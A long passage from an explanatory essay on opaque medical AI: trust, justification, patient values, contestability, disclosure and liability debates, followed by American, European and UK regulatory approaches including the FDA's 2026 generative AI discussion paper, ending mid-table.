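Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* illustrates the difference with a bridge and a colleague. A bridge that collapses has failed, but a colleague who lets you down may have betrayed you, because she made a commitment and could have kept it. The argument goes roughly like this:

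1. To trust someone is to depend on their goodwill as well as their skill.
2. A model has no goodwill and cannot make a commitment.
3. Patients can therefore rely on a model but cannot trust it.
4. If patients have to rely on models for medical decisions, there may be less trust in their care.

In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reject the assumption that all trust works like trust between people. They define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing one's checks on whatever makes it reliable. In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) adds that Hatherley's conclusion does not follow from every philosophical account of trust. This part of the dispute is largely about what the word "trust" means, but Ferrario's definition has a practical use because it raises the question of who is still checking. A doctor can reasonably stop rechecking every output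 only if somebody at the hospital keeps checking the model as a whole.

The last step matters more to patients, and the best reply is that they can trust the people who chose, tested and use the model. Patients already do this when a doctor relies on a laboratory's blood analyser. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* reports that obstetricians and midwives wanted AI that reads recordings of a baby's heartbeat to be reliable, and that they expected to keep the authority to decide for themselves.

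This reply is weaker for an autonomous system such as IDx-DR, where no doctor checks the photographs, so the clinic or the company has to answer for the result. But the objection has little to do with opacity, because a risk score simple enough to fit on an index card has no goodwill either.

### Must a doctor be able to give reasons?

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is often not enough. His argument has three premises:

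1. Doctors are responsible for the evidence they bring to a decision, so they must be able to justify it and discuss it with the patient.
2. When doctor and patient decide together, the patient needs to know why one option looks better than another.
3. An opaque model's output does not include that reason.

Holm concludes that a doctor who has only a model's output cannot justify using it in a shared decision. He borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque model ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the model's accuracy, but not why this operation should work better than a smaller one. Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

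The best reply is that the woman needs reasons for the operation, which differ from reasons for the model's output. Trials may show how often cancer returns after each operation. The model could also estimate her chances of survival and recurrence under each option, instead of just ranking the options. It would be just as opaque, but she and her doctor could discuss the estimates.

The reply is weaker if the model recommends the larger operation when trials favour the smaller one for women like her. The reason must then be something particular about her that nobody can identify. Her doctor could still defend the recommendation if researchers had checked how patients fared when the model departed from the usual advice, but the model's overall accuracy would not show how those patients fared.

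A doctor without reasons may also find it hard to know when to overrule the model. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the model is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Model wrong | 425 | 75 |

The doctor and the model disagree in 1,850 cases, and the model is right in 77% of these. If the doctor always overrules the model, she loses the benefit of its greater accuracy, but if she never does, she accepts 425 mistakes that she would have avoided alone. To do better than the model, she needs some way to recognise those 425 cases.

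Explanations might help clinicians catch a model's errors, but the evidence that they do is weak. Checking the output against facts the model did not have may work better. Doctors still want to understand the output. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. These results are a good reason to expect doctors to resist opaque tools, although more trust helps patients only when the tool is right.

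### Recommendations that contain value judgments

A diagnosis can be true whatever the patient wants, but the best treatment depends partly on what she cares about. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used this point to criticise Watson for Oncology, the program that recommended cancer treatments. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes how Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering its quality. The objection can be put in three steps:

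1. To recommend a treatment, a model has to weigh outcomes against each other, for example longer life against less pain.
2. The patient may weigh them differently.
3. The model's predictions can therefore all be correct and its recommendation still be wrong for her.

Take two invented treatments. Treatment A gives a patient 30 months of life, 12 of them with severe side effects. Treatment B gives her 22 months, two of them with severe side effects. Let *w* be how much she values a month with side effects, where a good month counts as 1:

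value of A = 18 + 12*w*

value of B = 20 + 2*w*

A is better for her if *w* is above 0.2, and B is better if it is below. A model that maximises length of life treats *w* as 1 for everybody, so it always recommends A.

A doctor who knows what a model maximises may still be unable to tell whether its recommendation fits the patient's values. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who would accept severe discomfort to live until her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. A model trained to maximise length of life might still recommend palliative care, because it predicts that chemotherapy will not give her enough time. Bob cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it fits what Alice wants.

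McDougall proposes designing AI that can take different patients' values into account. A simple way to do this is to have the model predict what each treatment would do and let the patient weigh the outcomes. If Bob had the predicted survival times, he and Alice could see that neither treatment was likely to keep her alive until the birth, and she might then choose comfort. They would not need to know how the model calculated those times.

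This answers most of the objection, although predictions can steer people too. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* points out that AI tools affect which information people see and how they perceive uncertainty. A screen that shows survival in large type and pain in a footnote encourages people to give survival more weight. Even a diagnostic model's cut-off reflects a value judgment. Staff can examine both the screen and the cut-off without knowing how the model works internally.

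### How does a patient contest a result?

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who wrote about justification) argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest AI diagnoses. They assume that patients have a right to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and that patients need information about how a decision was made to challenge it effectively. If nobody can provide that information, patients can make little use of the right.

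They want patients to have information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the system and the staff. This is less than a full account of the model's computation, and a hospital could provide much of it for an opaque model. A patient could correct an error in her recorded body weight and have the model run again, ask how often the model is wrong for people her age, or ask for a second opinion.

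This works best for diagnoses, because a biopsy or another scan can often show who was right. It works less well when a model decides who gets something scarce. If a model ranks a patient low for a donor kidney, she can check her data, but no later test will show that she deserved a higher place. She may complain that the model gives too much weight to, for example, an old illness, and if the model is opaque, nobody can fully confirm or rule this out. The hospital could give her a partial answer by changing that detail and seeing whether her rank moves. The case for readable rules is therefore stronger in rationing than in diagnosis.

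The right to challenge also requires a person to hear the challenge. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published its evidence from patients, staff and companies in June 2026. Healthcare professionals warned that staff, especially junior ones, may not feel safe questioning an AI output. Patients in focus groups wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where needed.

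### What should patients be told?

A doctor could tell a patient that AI took part in her care, how well it performs, or how it works. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a Note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes a duty to disclose AI's involvement. The Note relies on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would think important to her decision. Rodriguez argues that AI's involvement can meet this standard because courts already care who makes a medical judgment, for instance when one surgeon replaces another or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

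The proposed rule would apply when AI plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, but not when it is only a background tool. It would not require a technical explanation or give patients a veto over AI.

The rule is a sensible minimum because hospitals can follow it even with a completely opaque model. However, "meaningful" will be hard to define. Software that sharpens a scan is probably a background tool, and software that drafts the report probably isn't. Software that ranks scans by urgency is harder to classify, because it adds nothing to the report but could delay a diagnosis by hours.

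Knowing that AI took part also does little to help a patient decide what to do. "AI helped read your mammogram" is true whether the tool finds more cancers or misses them. A reasonable patient deciding whether to have a biopsy would probably find it more useful to know how well the model performs. Her doctor could say, for example, that about 34 in 100 people with a positive result have the disease, and that nobody can trace how the model reaches its results. If nobody has tested the model on patients like her, the doctor should say that too.

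Requiring doctors to explain how the model works would amount to banning opaque models. Doctors don't have to meet that standard to prescribe lithium.

Hospitals can't always tell patients about the use of AI before treatment. A stroke patient may be unable to speak, and delay could damage more of her brain. The hospital can tell her afterwards, which still matters if something went wrong. Lawyers, clinicians and regulators at one of the National Commission's discussions noted that patients may not know AI influenced their care, which makes it harder for them to get compensation.

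### Who answers for an error nobody could foresee?

AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts cited in an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson on Mondaq. A patient harmed by a model therefore can't sue it, and would usually have to show that a doctor or hospital was negligent or that the product was defective. Both are difficult to show with an opaque model, because it may be unclear what caused the error and whether anyone should have prevented it.

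Many errors that seem unforeseeable can be partly foreseen. IDx-DR missed about one case in eight in its trial, so the company and its customers knew it would miss some patients, though nobody could know which ones. They could plan for this by repeating the test regularly and setting money aside for compensation. An error is harder to foresee when it comes from a shortcut that nobody has found, as with the COVID-19 models that responded to metal markers.

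Doctors fear that they will be blamed both for following a model when it is wrong and for overruling it when it is right. At a discussion with eight organisations, mostly AI healthcare companies, participants worried that healthcare professionals could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors that the software or the wider system helped to cause. Participants in another discussion, with 18 organisations, concluded that clinicians and the National Health Service may bear most of the financial risk, although they have little control over how companies design the tools. This is partly an interested view, because the participants included medical defence organisations, which represent doctors in liability cases. But company contracts and the label "decision support" do make it easier to shift responsibility to the doctor.

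The MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) shows wide dissatisfaction with the law. The MHRA, the UK regulator that the Commission advises, received 761 responses. Between 77% and 88% of each main group thought that the law on liability was unfit for AI or had gaps. The groups disagreed about how serious the problem was:

- 75% of patients and members of the public called existing laws unfit for AI.
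- 50% of healthcare professionals and 49% of healthcare providers agreed with them.
- 62% of industry respondents chose the milder answer, that existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty.

Browne Jacobson describes the milder answer as "significant gaps", which makes the criticism sound stronger than it was. The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the whole country. They agreed that responsibilities need to be clearer but disagreed about who should be liable.

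Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American healthcare provider groups asked the FDA in 2026 to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers would benefit from this change, but their argument is convincing for faults in the model itself. It is less convincing for faults that arise from how a hospital uses the model.

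One way to divide responsibility is by who could have prevented the harm:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| An update made the model worse | The company |
| The hospital changed its scanners and did not test the model again | The hospital |
| The doctor knew an important fact that the model lacked, and ignored it | The doctor |
| The model made an error that reasonable testing would not have found | Nobody is clearly at fault |

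In the case in the last row, it would be unfair to blame anyone, but the patient still needs help. The law could make the company pay without proof of fault, or create a compensation fund like the ones some countries have for vaccine injuries. Companies would then have a reason to keep looking for hidden faults. But the cost could be high. If one use in 10,000 led to a payment of $200,000, the average cost would be $20 per use. AI Consult costs 4 cents per patient to run, so adding $20 to the cost of a similar tool could make it unaffordable for the clinics that need it most.

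Taking responsibility for an error also involves more than compensation. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, hospital governance and regulatory oversight, and proposes deciding in advance who will monitor a system, investigate incidents and inform patients. Someone can have these duties even if nobody could have foreseen the error. If nobody has them, the hospital may compensate a patient but leave the fault uncorrected, so that it can harm others.

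### What the public prefers

Patients might accept less explanation in return for more accuracy. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days in February 2019, they heard from experts, questioned them and discussed four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between three systems:

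- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation.
- System C was more accurate than an expert but could give no explanation.

| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
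| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Beforehand, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. In the medical cases, they thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that could help people do better in future.

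The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between medicine and the other uses. A kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke about the medical systems, while the witnesses for the other two uses were people who would operate them. The study also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, which Rudin disputes for many tasks. The organisers told the jurors that System C was more accurate, whereas a real hospital may have only a company's benchmark score. The jurors' votes therefore support using an opaque model that has proved more accurate, but not one that a company merely says is more accurate.

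Later UK research found similar priorities. In the National Commission's focus groups with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities, participants cared more about accountability for harm than about technical explanations. A December 2025 poll of 2,214 adults put explainability among the public's top priorities for regulation, alongside safety and accountability. This does not necessarily conflict with the other findings, because people can want explanations and still give them up for accuracy, and the poll's summary does not indicate that respondents were asked to choose.

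In the poll, removing human oversight also made every use of AI less acceptable to people, especially the riskier clinical ones. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people largely support medical AI if it is accurate and humans oversee it.

In the randomised study with NOHARM cases, doctors using GPT-5.4 wrote worse plans than the leading models did alone. A doctor who has only seconds to approve each output may add little but still be blamed for mistakes. A hospital that promises human oversight should therefore give its staff enough time to disagree with the model, and measure how many of the model's mistakes they catch.

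## What regulators ask of an opaque system

Before a company can sell a medical AI system, the United States and the European Union mainly require evidence that it performs well enough for its intended use. Neither requires the company to trace how its model turns an input into an output. But in the United States, opacity can make a product ineligible for an exemption from review, and the European Union will soon require companies to help users interpret a system's output. The United Kingdom is still reforming its rules.

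### Software that escapes American device law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress decided that some software for supporting clinical decisions is not a medical device. The FDA does not review such software before sale. To qualify, it has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
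2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first condition because it analyzes medical images, even if anyone can follow how it works. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third because its advice doesn't go to a health professional. Opacity matters for the fourth, which requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. If a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and displays the patient's kidney test and the guideline that calls for the reduction, the doctor can check both in a minute. If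 a program displays only "sepsis risk: 78%", the doctor can't review the basis for that number.

The FDA's guidance asks companies to describe in plain language the methods and data behind the software and how well it did in validation. The "basis" of a recommendation therefore does not have to be the model's mechanism, and a language model might meet the condition by citing a guideline and a blood result, even though nobody can trace its computation. This works well if the cited facts justify the recommendation, but badly if the model has left out a fact that points the other way, because the doctor can't review a fact that isn't shown.

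In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The old version generally required software to offer several options, because the FDA thought a single recommendation directed the doctor instead of supporting her. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the requirement for independent review remains. The change therefore does not help an opaque model that gives a single answer without explanation.

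If software fails a condition, the FDA regulates it as a medical device according to its risk, rather than banning it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

The drawback of the exemption is that a formula any doctor can read may reach hospitals without the FDA checking its accuracy, while an opaque model with the same purpose has to go through review. Epic's first sepsis model was a simple formula, and it missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is useful, but it doesn't show how often the recommendations are right.

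### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the device law. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device that is already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA's test runs roughly as follows:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
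2. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.
3. The company's data must then show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

An opaque model can pass this test because a company can compare the model's results with the predicate's without knowing how either works. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, says more than 96% of AI devices went through this route, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

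The weakness of this route is that it compares a new device with an older product, not with the care patients would otherwise get. Small losses in performance can also build up from one predicate to the next, as they can over a series of non-inferiority trials. Newer devices are often better than older ones, so this need not happen, but the route does little to prevent it. The route also helps explain why so few AI devices have been tested in trials that measure patients' outcomes.

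A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, as the maker of IDx-DR did in 2018. Once authorised, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

All three routes involve some description of the model. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what a submission for an AI device should contain, including the model's design, its training data and its performance across patient groups. A company can supply all of this for an opaque model, just as Poplin's team could describe its retinal model without knowing which features the model used.

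### The discussion paper of August 2026

These routes suit software that takes one kind of input and returns one of a few outputs. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into them. Even with fixed wording, a description of a patient with 20 yes-or-no findings can take over a million forms (2²⁰).

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not set out what evidence companies should submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

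*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FDA cites two recent studies. Both concluded that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules, so they proposed testing it in the way that medicine trains, examines and licenses doctors. Neither the studies nor the FDA, as quoted there, calls for an explanation of the model.

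The FDA first suggests judging risk on two scales. One is how independently the device acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples:

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
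|---|---|---|
| The device informs or advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| The device acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so its opinions of the paper need some caution, but its summary is the most detailed one.

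Giving instructions could raise a device's risk, even if the device adds "talk to your doctor." So could a chat that begins with general information and gradually turns into advice. Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a fault, as does sending too few people. The law firm WSGR adds that even a plain measurement can carry significant risk if users can't tell whether it is correct. Opacity could therefore count against a device indirectly, by leaving users unable to check it.

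#### Exams first, then the clinic

The FDA would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. This is sensible, because instructions, search tools and safety filters can all change how the same model performs. The first stage would be benchmarking, with ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its task and signals uncertainty |
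| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering of information, calculations and clear communication |
| Generalisability | Stable answers when the wording changes, and equal quality across groups of patients |
| Acting on its own, where relevant | Safe planning, detection of tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps |

None of the ten elements requires anyone to trace the model's computation. Companies would have to set the passing criteria in advance. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of the company and of the developer of the underlying model. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

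The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. From the least to the most demanding, they are:

1. Running the device on past patients' data.
2. Running it in a working clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Testing it with actors trained to play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Running a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

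Not every device would need the fifth form of testing, but London's conditions include a prospective trial against standard care before routine use. The lighter forms may be enough for software that finds a well-understood disease in an image, since doctors already know that finding it helps. They are less convincing for general medical advice, because a tool like AI Consult could do well in the fourth form without making patients healthier.

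The analogy with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because a device tested only on benchmarks and old records would have had the equivalent of a doctor's exam but not the years of supervised practice. Shadow deployment is closer to that practice, but because it hides the device's outputs, it can't show how doctors or patients would respond to them.

The agency has not chosen a comparator. WSGR lists several that the agency is considering, including a panel of clinicians, typical clinicians in practice, and the care a patient would get without the device. These can set very different standards. If a device only has to match the median doctor, and doctors see equal numbers of patients, about half of patients already have a doctor at least as good as the device. Replacing those doctors with the device would make care worse for many patients, though it might help the rest. The care patients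 would otherwise get is still the better default.

The FDA comes closest to asking what is inside a model in a proposal for a confidential file that the model's developer could submit voluntarily. Companies that build devices on the model could refer to the file in their own applications. According to Innolitics, it could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare. This information would help reviewers judge, for instance, whether test cases might have been in the training data. But the file would not explain how the model reached a particular diagnosis.

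### Objections to the FDA's ideas

The FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice after the deadline of 19 October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of AI models, supports the two scales but makes several objections:

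- The FDA gives no clear criteria for placing a device on either scale, so similar products could end up in different places.
- The scales should guide how much evidence a company needs, and should not become a new system of legal classes by the back door.
- A small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to a large difference in what it must do.
- Advice to patients is not always riskier than advice to doctors. Information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment differs from an instruction to change a dose today.
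- "Competency" suggests a general, human-like ability. The FDA should test whether a device performs particular tasks.

The last objection is the strongest, since a model's exam score is poor evidence of skills the exam did not test. Testing the model on the task itself also makes it clearer which use the evidence covers. The point about patients is partly right. Some patient-facing tools are harmless, but members of the public have done worse with chatbots than without them, so a company that sells to patients should have to test its product with patients.

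The Chamber also wants companies and standards bodies to help develop the tests. Companies know their products well but would benefit from easy tests, so independent experts would have to set the passing standard.

Another critic, Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, argues that the proposal's benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she also points out that the FDA has not explained how companies should decide what a device with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that explanation, nobody can set sensible passing criteria. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each position on its two scales requires, or how those positions relate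 to the existing device classes.

Covington notes that the FDA leaves a more basic gap by not saying which generative tools are devices. If the FDA decides that general chatbots such as ChatGPT are not devices, even excellent device rules won't apply to what is probably the most common medical use of generative AI.

The most disputed question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitor their devices closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because trials can bankrupt a small company before it has anything to sell. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Such a trade saves the company money immediately but exposes patients to extra risk until monitoring finds a fault, so the case for it is better when errors are easy to notice and reverse.

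None of this is close to becoming law. Lenz thinks the pre-release tests fit within existing procedures, but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington notes that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to its main guidance only years later.

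### What European law requires

Article 61 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to show from clinical data that its device is safe and performs as intended. For most diagnostic software, a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess devices, checks this evidence before the product goes on sale. Europe has no central device regulator equivalent to the FDA.

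Under official guidance, the manufacturer of medical software has to show that the output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software produces the output accurately, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. The first requirement relates most closely to the disease mechanism. It is easy to meet for a model that finds fluid around the lungs, because doctors already know what such fluid means, and harder for a model that predicts heart attacks from retinal photographs. But the manufacturer only has to show an association, which it can do with data even if nobody can explain the association.

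European manufacturers can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device, but the two devices must also have similar technical properties, including software algorithms. A company with an opaque model may struggle to show this, particularly if a competitor keeps the other device's details secret.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further duties. It classes an AI product as high-risk if device law already requires a notified body to assess it, which covers most diagnostic AI. Two articles deal with understanding and control:

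- **Article 13** requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, where applicable.
- **Article 14** requires people to be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it.

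The Act does not define how much transparency is enough. Article 13 seems to require less than an explanation of each output, given the words "where applicable" and the long list of facts about performance, though it could be read more strictly. On the weaker reading, an opaque model can comply if its users know what it is for, how often it is wrong and when not to use it. This reading also seems better for patients, since a strict duty to explain would encourage companies to add untested heat maps as explanations.

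Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it. This right applies only to uses on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. The person who used the system must give the explanation, which need not trace the model's computation.

The Act originally applied these duties to the separate list from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A device already on sale by the later date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed no longer applying these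 articles directly to medical devices and putting any extra AI requirements into device law. If lawmakers adopt that proposal, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply in their present form to most medical AI.

### One chest X-ray reader under both regimes

Suppose a company has trained an opaque model on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The model flags images that probably show pneumonia, and a radiologist still reads every image.

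In the United States, the model cannot qualify for the decision-support exemption, even if it explains each output perfectly, because it analyses images. The company would probably compare it with a similar image-reading device that the FDA has already cleared. If the model finds 90 of 100 pneumonias and the older device found 88%, the new model could still be worse, because the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%.

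The source of the test images matters just as much, as Zech's pneumonia models showed. A reviewer needs results from hospitals that supplied no training data, and from patients who have not yet received treatment.

In the European Union, the same company would go to a notified body. Its software would be in at least the second-lowest of the four main risk classes, and probably a higher one, because a missed pneumonia can make a patient seriously ill. The link between cloudy lungs and pneumonia is well established, so the company could focus on showing that the model finds pneumonia accurately in the intended patients. From August 2028, under the present text, it would also have to tell radiologists about the model's weaknesses and make sure they can overrule it.

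If the company changes the product's intended use, the requirements change even if the underlying model stays the same:

| | Marks suspected pneumonia | Drafts the full report for a radiologist | Reports normal X-rays with no radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| American exemption | No | No | No |
| Likely American route | Similarity to a cleared device | De Novo, unless a suitable predicate exists | De Novo or premarket approval |
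| FDA discussion paper | Doesn't apply unless the model is generative | Applies, with a radiologist as a safeguard | Applies if generative, with high independence |
| European device law | Clinical evidence and a notified body | The same, for every finding the report covers | The same, with evidence that it is safe without a radiologist |
| AI Act, if unchanged | Radiologist can overrule the mark | Radiologist can correct the draft | Staff can monitor and stop the system |

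Products in the second column now exist. In 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, two generative systems that draft reports for radiologists. The designation speeds up the agency's work with a company but does not authorise it to sell the product. The Congressional Research Service found no generative device that the FDA appeared to have authorised. Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, which may explain why the two counts differ.

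The third product exists in Europe. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. If it missed a pneumonia, the patient's record would show a normal result. The company would need to measure how often that happens by having radiologists independently read thousands of X-rays that the model had classified as normal. A heat map would help little, since nobody has a reason to open an image reported as normal.

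## Release in stages and monitoring afterwards

Even if radiologists had checked thousands of the X-rays that ChestLink reported as normal, their results would only describe the patients and scanners of that time, so someone has to keep checking after release. Every medical device needs this monitoring, but people who know how a device works also know where to look for problems. A pulse oximeter, for example, is a clip that measures blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Anyone who knows this can work out that dark nail varnish might disturb the reading, and can test for it before a patient is harmed.

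Nobody can work out a complete list of faults for an opaque model. Researchers can guess at likely ones, such as reliance on hospital-specific markers, but they may miss the one that matters. A hospital therefore has to monitor the model's accuracy across all its patients, as well as at known weak points.

### Learner plates for new models

One of the 44 recommendations that the UK's National Commission published on 10 September 2026 is that a new model should first work under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early users would be healthcare providers that can show they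 are ready for AI.

The Commission also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a product is in use, a public way to look up safety problems with a particular device, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Many companies place their own AI software in Class I, the lowest risk class, and the Commission thinks some of it needs more oversight than self-registration.

Lawrence Tallon, the head of the MHRA, said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. This conflates drift with changes to the model itself. A frozen model does not learn from the patients it sees, but its accuracy can still drift as patients or scanners change. Monitoring is the remedy for drift, while updates to the model need testing before release.

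The L-plate comparison also suits some systems better than others. A radiologist supervising a pneumonia model can look at the X-ray, just as a driving instructor can see the road. But no doctor can tell from a retinal photograph whether the patient will have a heart attack in the next few years. Someone supervising a model like Poplin's could stop absurd outputs, but would have to wait years to learn whether the ordinary ones were right.

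MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but no law has changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has committed only to exploring staged authorisation and will publish a detailed plan for all the reforms by spring 2027. The government's health bill would also allow a new licensing system, in which the MHRA might assess devices itself instead of leaving this to outside bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

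Whoever writes the detailed rules will have to decide when a supervised stage ends. If nobody sets the number of cases and the highest acceptable error rate beforehand, a company can continue the stage until its results look good. Supervision also takes staff, and Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

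### Approving an update before it exists

A company must normally return to the regulator before making a significant change to an authorised device. This is awkward when a developer could improve its model every month. The Commission recommends "predetermined change control plans", which the FDA already uses, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes. In such a plan, the company states which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what result an update must achieve. Once the regulator has approved the plan, updates that stay within it need no new application.

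A plan for the pneumonia model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on X-rays from two new makes of scanner |
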